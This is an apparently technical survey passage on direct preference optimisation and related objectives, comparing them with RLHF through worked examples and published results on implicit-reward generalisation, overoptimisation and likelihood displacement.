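Predicting which of two responses people prefer is a classification problem, and statisticians have many losses for classification. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, used this to put DPO in a wider family. If $\rho_\theta$ is the difference between the two log ratios (3 in the example), the general loss is

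$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[f(\beta \rho_\theta)\big],$$

where $f$ is typically a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. Two other well-known members are SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) and IPO (identity preference optimisation). The table shows their losses at four values of the implicit reward gap $z = \beta\rho_\theta$.

| Objective | $f(z)$ | $z = 0$ | $z = 0.3$ | $z = 1$ | $z = 3$ |
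|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\ 1 - z)$ | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | $(z - 1)^2$ | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0 | 4.00 |

The original SLiC loss also has a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out. The objectives differ most when the gap is large. SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches 1, and IPO shrinks it if it exceeds 1. DPO keeps widening the gap if the labels never disagree, which IPO was designed to prevent.

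Tang and colleagues proved that the policy that exactly minimises any loss in this family is also the optimal RLHF policy for a reward model trained with the same $f$. Switching from DPO to IPO is therefore like changing how RLHF trains its reward model while keeping the second stage, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty, the same.

Before training reaches that minimum, these losses restrain the policy differently from a KL penalty. Near the starting point, the loss is approximately

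$$f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_\theta] + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\, \mathbb{E}[\rho_\theta^2].$$

The second term widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses, and the third holds it near zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the third term as analogous to a KL penalty. But Tang and colleagues showed that the gradient of the KL divergence is the gradient of a similar squared term averaged over responses sampled from the current policy, whereas a DPO-type loss averages over the labelled pairs. If the policy starts producing a new kind of response, a KL penalty therefore acts on it directly and the DPO loss does not. In their summarisation experiments, the squared term tracked the KL divergence fairly well when $\beta$ was large, but less well when $\beta$ was small and the policy moved further from the reference policy.

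### The arguments for DPO

The most common argument is that DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) presents DPO as a response to three problems with reinforcement learning: reward hacking, the computation needed to generate responses during training, and instability. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, name reward hacking and mode collapse as problems of the reinforcement learning stage, and say that RLHF's limitations led to interest in methods without a reward model. They credit DPO with needing less computation and being more stable, but do not explain how it would prevent mode collapse.

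DPO never uses a reward model to score newly generated responses, so Dai and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation caused by overrated out-of-distribution responses cannot arise, although DPO can still overfit its preference pairs. In their experiments, DPO beat a badly overoptimised PPO policy 62% of the time, but won only 26% of comparisons with their own reinforcement learning method.

Rafailov and colleagues based their case for DPO mainly on stability and simplicity. PPO's updates can be very noisy unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline for each prompt, and in their analysis the natural baseline is $\beta \log Z(x)$. PPO can estimate a baseline with an extra network, which is hard to train, and some earlier work used the reward of a human-written response instead. DPO needs no baseline because $Z(x)$ cancels out of its loss.

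They also said that DPO needs almost no tuning. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and kept the other settings nearly the same throughout. Tang and colleagues later found that performance depended more on choosing the right $\beta$ than on which loss in the family they used, so $\beta$ still needs tuning.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested how well DPO optimises a known reward. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. The model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and the classifier's scores determined which continuation was preferred in each of the six pairs. The researchers measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps across 22 training runs with different methods and settings.

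DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It even outperformed a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. That version had no reward-model errors to exploit, so DPO's advantage over it must have come from better optimisation. The result supports the argument about stability but does not show that DPO protects against a faulty reward.

For summarisation, they used the human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. They then tested the same policies, without further training, on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

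| Win rate against the reference summary | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, temperature 0 | 61% | 57% |
| News articles, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

In summaries of Reddit posts, PPO's win rate fell sharply at higher sampling temperatures, at worst to the level of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's was much steadier. Human judges compared DPO's summaries at temperature 0.25 with PPO's at temperature 0 and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with these judges about as often as they agreed with one another. Only GPT-4 judged the news summaries, however, and Kirk and colleagues later found that GPT-4 and human labellers could disagree about news summaries, so the news results are weaker evidence. Rafailov and colleagues called those results initial evidence that DPO can generalise as well as PPO.

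The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations and Pythia-2.8B, another open model. No suitable SFT model was available, so the reference policy was Pythia fine-tuned on the preferred responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the preferred ones in the test set, and it did about as well as or better than choosing the best of 128 samples with a reward model. The comparison with PPO was less informative because a publicly available PPO model trained on the same dataset did not beat untuned Pythia at any prompt or temperature tried. The paper therefore used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

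Steadier quality at high temperatures could make it easier to sample varied responses without losing quality, but Rafailov and colleagues did not measure how varied the responses were in any of these experiments.

### The same optimum

If DPO and RLHF have unlimited comparisons, and their networks can represent the true reward and the optimal policy, they learn the same policy. This follows from DPO's derivation, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves it. The DPO policy is then exactly as narrow as the RLHF policy and amplifies majority preferences just as strongly.

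Rafailov and colleagues credited the KL term, which both DPO and RLHF use, with maintaining diversity and preventing collapse to single high-reward answers. Any diversity advantage for DPO must therefore come from how training departs from the optimum of the shared objective. One possible source is a feedback loop in reinforcement learning, where common correct answers appear in more samples and so become even more common. Basic DPO does not have this loop because it trains on a fixed set of pairs.

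In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods do not share an objective when the reference policy favours a rejected response so strongly that the optimal policy still favours it. In the beach example, if 73% of people prefer the fuller summary, the reward gap is 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises that summary's log odds by 10, from −12 under the reference policy to −2, so the shorter summary is still about seven times as probable.

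However, this is the optimum for RLHF as well as for DPO. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also end up favouring the rejected response, but they treat that as the correct trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The example therefore shows a weakness in the objective that both methods share. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to correct such a policy. In the example, the weight on the pair would fall from 0.5 at the start to 0.23 by the time the two summaries were equally probable, which would slow training but not stop it.

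### When the networks or data are limited

Shi and colleagues also compared the methods when the networks cannot represent the ideal solution, still assuming unlimited data. They measured performance as true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

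If the reward model is too limited, RLHF passes its errors on to the policy, while DPO can learn the right policy directly from the comparisons. This is an advantage when developers use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. If the policy is too limited, RLHF can still learn the true reward and then find the best policy available. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, which may not be the one with the highest true reward.

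Shi and colleagues constructed a task where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features and RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while RLHF can reduce its error to roughly $k \log d / n$ by looking for a reward that uses few features. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, $d$ is about 100 times $k \log d$. Skipping the reward model can therefore waste data, but reward models in practice are not usually trained to find so few features, so the ratio is not an estimate for language models.

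Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that RLHF and DPO also produce the same policy with limited data, however few the comparisons, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, the policy class contains the ideal solutions, and training finds the exact optimum. Under these conditions, DPO gives no protection against reward misgeneralisation. If an explicit reward model would learn from the data to overrate long answers, DPO's implicit reward would learn the same bias, and the policy would write long answers.

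Their result also makes it puzzling that reinforcement learning often does better in practice, since fitting a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging responses is often easier to learn than producing them, so a simple reward model narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. On this view, the separate reward model that DPO removes can be an advantage.

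### Responses outside the data

DPO does avoid scoring unfamiliar responses during training, but this does not mean that the policy avoids producing them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives a minimal example. A prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The data contain two comparisons of the first and second responses, and each wins one. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy gives the first two equal probability. A policy that produces each of them 50% of the time has the same loss as one that produces each 1% of the time and the third, which nobody has judged, 98% of the time.

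An explicit reward model trained on these comparisons would have the same gap, because nothing in the data determines its score for the third response. During reinforcement learning, though, the policy would sample that response, the reward model would score it, and the KL penalty would discourage the policy from overproducing it. The score might be wrong, and training on such errors is how RLHF overoptimises. Basic DPO avoids this error because it doesn't score sampled responses, but it also has no direct signal that the response has become common. Changes in the response's probability depend on how the network generalises from the labelled pairs.

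In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open what form overoptimisation would take without an explicit reward, and how DPO policies generalise to unfamiliar inputs compared with policies trained with one. DPO's win rate declined slightly late in training in their dialogue experiment, and they said this might already be overoptimisation.

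## How well the reward implicit in a DPO model generalises

DPO trains no separate reward model, but the policy it trains implicitly assigns a reward to each response. Researchers can test this implicit reward as they would an explicit reward model, by measuring how often it ranks the preferred response higher in held-out preference pairs.

The test is relevant to reward misgeneralisation because a DPO policy is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. If that reward is too high for some kind of response, the policy already gives such responses too much probability. Some developers also use the implicit reward to label new responses for further training, which can spread its errors.

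### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compares the reward implicit in a DPO model with a separately trained reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained both on the same comparisons, starting from the same models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B). The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, the chat dataset Arena, or UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

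Both rewards fitted the training data about equally well. The explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments when tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and in over 90% when tested on the other datasets. The margins were modest, however. Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed them one at a time, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two Llama-3-8B models write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in both tests.

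The difference also affected later training. In *iterative DPO*, the policy generates responses to new prompts, a reward ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues started from a DPO policy with a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised the win rate to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but to only 11.1% with labels from the policy's own implicit reward.

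The gap is larger on *RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model of similar size, ranked 70.0% correctly. This comparison is less controlled because the two models were not trained on the same pairs, so some of the gap may come from the data.

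### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

It is surprising that the two rewards differ at all, since researchers can train them with the same loss, data and starting network. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the gap to the one remaining difference, which is how each score is read out of the network:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_k \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

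Here $h(x,y)$ is the *hidden representation*, a list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the whole response, and $u$ is a list of learned weights. Hidden representations tend to encode meaning, so two responses that mean the same thing usually get similar explicit scores. The implicit reward instead adds up a term for each token $y_k$, given the tokens before it, $y_{<k}$, so it depends directly on the wording.

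Suppose the policy must say in one word how the man in the Reddit post will get to the beach. People prefer "cycling" to "driving", and the paraphrases "biking" and "motoring" do not appear in the training data. A language model turns a score for each word into probabilities that add up to 1. If training raises the score of "cycling" by 1 and lowers that of "driving" by 1, the probabilities change as follows.

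| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling (preferred) | 40% | 69.7% | 0.55 |
| Biking | 30% | 19.2% | −0.45 |
| Driving (rejected) | 20% | 4.7% | −1.45 |
| Motoring | 10% | 6.4% | −0.45 |

"Biking" means the same as the preferred answer, "cycling", but it loses implicit reward because training moves probability from the other words to "cycling". "Biking" and "motoring" end up with the same implicit reward, so the policy has learned nothing about which of the two is better.

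An explicit reward model can avoid this. When a training step updates only $u$, the score of any other response $y$ changes in proportion to

$$h(x,y) \cdot \big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the network represents "biking" much as it represents "cycling", and "motoring" much as it represents "driving", the step raises "biking" relative to "motoring".

Razin and colleagues proved a general result for one-token responses and fixed hidden representations. The implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that are absent from training, however well the hidden representations capture meaning, while an explicit reward model can rank these pairs correctly.

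With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing, because a training step can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response and raise that of a paraphrase of the rejected one. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models on four small models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate. The experiment updated the whole network, so the effect does not depend on fixed hidden representations.

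### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward on more realistic data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In the first experiment, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on pairs about mathematics and code. In the second, they trained on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. The table gives average accuracy across the six models.

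| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

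The implicit reward was less accurate when the wording changed but the subject did not. After training on RewardMATH, its accuracy fell almost to chance on another set of mathematics pairs, which the explicit reward models ranked nearly perfectly.

The implicit reward did as well as the explicit reward, or better, when the subject changed. After training on UltraFeedback, it was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the explicit reward on mathematics and code, and more accurate on those subjects than on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Razin and colleagues did not explain this advantage. The two rewards tied after training on RewardMATH, but that result is less informative because both were close to chance accuracy.

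These results make it harder to conclude simply that implicit rewards generalise worse out of distribution. Lin and colleagues mainly used chat, question-answering and summarisation datasets, so much of the distribution shift may have been in wording. The two studies' results also differ on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points. Razin and colleagues attribute this gap to the test responses being worded differently from the training responses, even when the content is similar.

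During preference training, the prompts usually come from the same source while the policy's responses change. This shift is more like a change of wording than a change of subject, so the explicit reward's advantage on new wording is probably the more relevant result for DPO. Explicit reward models can still rely on superficial cues such as length, and their own accuracy fell by almost 9 points on the paraphrased and translated responses.

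### Judging a response without being able to write it

An alternative explanation is that a DPO policy has to generate good responses as well as recognise them, whereas an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. If generating them is harder, this extra demand might make the implicit reward less accurate.

Razin and colleagues tested this with *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one can be very hard. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which the preferred response was a valid cycle and the rejected one was not. On new networks, the explicit reward model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit reward 99.3%. Yet the policy behind the implicit reward generated no valid cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

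This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, not how large it is. The policy can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without multiplying the total probability of correct responses by more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this factor is about 2.7. If the reference policy produces a correct response once in a million attempts, the new policy can rank responses perfectly while producing a correct one fewer than three times in a million.

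Swamy and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning often beats DPO because judging responses is easier to learn than producing them. That may still explain why the trained policies differ in quality, but it does not explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately.

Razin and colleagues also ruled out two smaller differences between the rewards as explanations for the gap. The implicit reward uses hidden representations from partway through a response, and it subtracts the reference policy's log probability. The gap remained when they trained explicit reward models on these intermediate representations and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward.

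### When no available policy fits the true reward

A different problem arises if the network cannot represent any policy whose implicit reward is the true reward. DPO's derivation assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response independently. Gopalan pointed out in the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that this is impossible for real language models. They have billions of weights, but there are far more possible prompt-response pairs, so changing one probability also changes others.

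Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does in this case. With unlimited data, it finds the available implicit reward that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \hat p_{ij}\big),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the true probability that people prefer $i$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. If some available reward fits every pair perfectly, the counts make no difference. Otherwise, DPO fits the most frequently compared pairs at the expense of the rest.

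Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. $\theta$ starts at 0, where all three responses are equally probable. Increasing the probability of A always decreases the probability of B.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A 73% of the time, and at $\beta = 1$ DPO matches this by setting $\theta = 1$. This makes B, the best response, much rarer. The implicit reward predicts that people would choose A over B 88% of the time, although they would choose B 73% of the time. The table shows how the result at $\beta = 1$ depends on which comparisons dominate the data.

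| Training | A | B | C | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, mostly A against B | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, mostly B against C | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each | 20.5% | 48.1% | 31.4% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
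| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 1.42 | 1.15 |

In the second row, DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training. RLHF cannot make the policy worse if its reward model is accurate and training finds the best available policy. The starting policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that scores at least as well as it after the penalty must have at least as high an expected reward.

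The failure occurs even with unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and a reference policy that produces every response equally often. But the example only proves that the failure is possible. A network with billions of weights has much more freedom than a policy with one weight and can fit most of its training comparisons, so conflicts between pairs may be much milder in practice.

### A proposed repair

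Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward during training. The offsets can account for parts of the true reward that the policy cannot represent. If the offsets were unrestricted, training could fit all the preferences with them alone and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore penalises offsets that would change which policy RLHF would choose.

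In the three-response example, this restriction means that A and B must have the same offset, while C's offset is free. Only $\theta$ can then fit people's preference for B over A. At $\beta = 1$, $\theta$ settles at −0.5 regardless of which pair is compared most often, provided the data include some comparisons of every pair. That gives B a probability of 50.6%, higher than at the start but below the 66.4% from RLHF. The restriction comes from an approximation that is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to its starting point.

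They also tested AuxDPO on language models. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before either. In tests that compared the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, AuxDPO beat DPO on all three models, although IPO did better in one case. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when the researchers trained only a small part of the network, where the theory predicts that a poor fit is more likely. These results are consistent with the theory, but the offsets add two adjustable numbers for every training pair and might help for other reasons, such as absorbing labelling errors.

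### Which network is the limiting one

Shi and colleagues used another three-response example to prove that RLHF can do better than DPO when only the policy is too limited, and that DPO can do better when only the reward model is too limited. Two responses have a reward of 1 and the third has a reward of 0, but the limited network always scores the third halfway between the other two.

If the policy has this limit, making one good response more likely than the bad one makes the other good response less likely than the bad one. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, DPO fits the data best by leaving the policy unchanged, so it still gives the bad response a third of the time. RLHF, given the true reward, can make the bad response rare by strongly favouring one of the good ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best available policy gives one good response about 99.995% of the time. Its expected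 reward is almost 1, compared with 0.67 for DPO, but it almost never gives the other good response. A less limited policy could have avoided this mode collapse.

If the explicit reward model has the same limit and the policy does not, the results reverse. The reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO can learn the optimal policy from the comparisons.

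Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in small experiments with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the limited policy, while a version of DPO that samples new responses during training did better with the limited reward model.

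They argue that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too limited. An explicit reward model only has to score finished responses. To match the optimal policy, a DPO policy has to choose each token according to the rewards of every possible continuation, weighted by how likely the reference policy is to produce it. This can be complicated even when the reward is simple. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models did better than implicit rewards when data were scarce.

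Training DPO on new comparisons of the current policy's responses does not always solve the problem. Shi and colleagues constructed one case where this made DPO outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO, and another where it did not help because the policy was too limited.

### From ranking responses to writing them

Ranking accuracy is an incomplete measure of a DPO policy because the implicit reward is relative to the reference policy. In the earlier DPO update example, the implicit reward ranked the two beach summaries correctly, but the policy was still far more likely to write the rejected one. Yang and colleagues define a set of policies with this problem, and a test of the implicit reward would count every such pair as correct.

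Accuracy also gives every test pair the same weight, regardless of how likely the policy is to write similar responses. Razin and colleagues caution that a reward model's usefulness depends on more than accuracy. In their experiments, for example, explicit reward models also separated the two responses in a pair by a wider margin, which can make reinforcement learning easier.

Lin and colleagues' iterative training results suggest that more accurate rewards can lead to better policies, but reward accuracy and policy quality do not always improve together. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a DPO policy's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs kept rising after its win rate against the reference policy had begun to fall.

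## Overoptimisation in DPO training

A DPO policy that ranks held-out pairs more accurately but wins fewer comparisons is overoptimised in much the same way as an RLHF policy, even though it was trained without a separate reward model. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues measured how widely this happens with the DPO, IPO and SLiC objectives.

### How win rates change during training

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which were first fine-tuned with supervision to summarise Reddit posts and then trained on about 92,000 pairs of summaries. Each model size and objective was tested with seven values of $\beta$, and each run made one pass through the data. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

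With all three objectives, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the SFT model grew, much like the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured in RLHF. In most runs with a weak KL constraint, the win rate peaked within the first quarter of the data, then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. No run used any preference pair twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

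The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the SFT model, performed worst and began to decline almost immediately. Larger models declined less. At the same $\beta$, IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO or SLiC, and the largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, $d(a - b\log d)$, also fitted these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this particular formula.

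GPT-4 was the only judge of quality. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints could be noise. GPT-4's ratings of summaries can also differ from people's, as Kirk and colleagues found. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appeared across objectives and model sizes. It also appeared when a different model, Gemma 2 2B, was trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

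Later experiments showed a similar pattern in larger models. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models and judged them with a highly ranked reward model. DPO and IPO models began to do worse when the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses grew very large, especially after 1,000 training steps. Researchers were still working on remedies in 2025, when *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposed importance sampling.

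### Length and misleading training statistics

DPO can exploit length, as RLHF does. Park and colleagues found that DPO models write longer responses as training goes on, without winning more comparisons after a certain point. Rafailov and colleagues tested Park's length correction on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but overoptimisation remained and may have worsened. At small KL divergences, the corrected model won less often than the standard one, although it did better once the comparison accounted for length.

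Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward could be explained by length alone. Length explained more in smaller models and in models that had stayed close to the reference policy. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or one held close to the reference by a KL constraint, relies on the simplest features that predict the labels. If so, a stronger KL constraint may limit overoptimisation in general but make the policy depend more on length.

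The usual training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had almost no correlation with the win rate. For IPO the correlation was weak, and existed only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was just as uninformative. To find the peak, a developer would have to generate responses during training and have a person or another model judge them.

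### Probability can flow to unrated responses

The DPO loss does not directly limit the probability of unrated responses. In the earlier example, three responses start out equally likely, the first two have each won one comparison, and nobody has rated the third.

| Probabilities of the three responses | Difference between the first two implicit rewards | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
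|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

All three policies minimise the DPO loss, although their KL divergences differ.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under conditions that contradictory labels can satisfy, infinitely many policies minimise the DPO loss and give some probability to responses outside the data. This can happen because a dataset with 92,000 pairs constrains at most 92,000 differences between log probabilities, while the number of possible responses is vastly larger.

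The researchers then tracked how training shifted probability in a small artificial task. A recurrent neural network made three choices in a row, each with three options, giving 27 possible sequences. The researchers fine-tuned it on three sequences and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, often concentrating it on a few of them. The DPO results varied considerably between repeated runs, as expected from a loss with many solutions. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the scarcity of data.

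DPO can overoptimise even when the preference labels are consistent. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) analyses the case where every response appears in only one pair and the policy can adjust each response's probability separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero, provided the preferred responses keep some probability, however small.

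They also worked out which responses gain probability in a *bag-of-words* model, which ignores word order and gives each word a single score. Suppose people prefer "he is cycling to the beach" to "he is driving to the beach". The sentences differ in only one word, so DPO raises the score of "cycling" and lowers the score of "driving". With a vocabulary of ten equally likely words, once both scores have changed by 3, the model writes "cycling" six times in a row 13% of the time, while the preferred sentence is about 25 times less likely than at the start. Real language models take word order into account, but the example shows how training can favour whatever sets the preferred response apart, rather than the response as a whole.

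### When the preferred response becomes less likely

*Likelihood displacement* occurs when preference training lowers the probability of preferred responses and moves that probability to other responses. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses both start with a log probability of −10, and after training they are at −12 and −20. Their log ratios are −2 and −10, a difference of 8. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward gap is 0.8, so the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the preferred response is now only about one-seventh as likely ($e^{-2} \approx 0.14$).

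Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that this can happen even with a single prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the preferred answer's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

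| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers with another meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | None notable |

In the last row, the probability went mainly to other spellings of "yes", such as the same word in lower case. Razin and colleagues call this displacement *benign* because the new responses are as good as the old ones. They call it *catastrophic* when the new responses are much worse, for example when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it answer "Yes".

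The cause is how a language model scores tokens. Each token has a list of learned weights, and its score is the dot product of those weights and the model's hidden representation of the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden representation along the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar weights, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise another token's score more than the preferred token's.

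Suppose each token has two weights, the first of which measures agreement. "Yes" has weights $(1, 1)$, "No" has $(-1, 1)$ and "Never", a stronger denial, has $(-2, 1)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves $(1, 0)$, which points towards agreement. A step of size 1 in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the scores of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. A model that initially gave "No" a probability of 90% and the other two 5% each would now give "No" 70%, "Yes" 29% and "Never" 1%. The step makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it also makes "Yes" almost six times as likely as before.

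For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden representations over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w.$$

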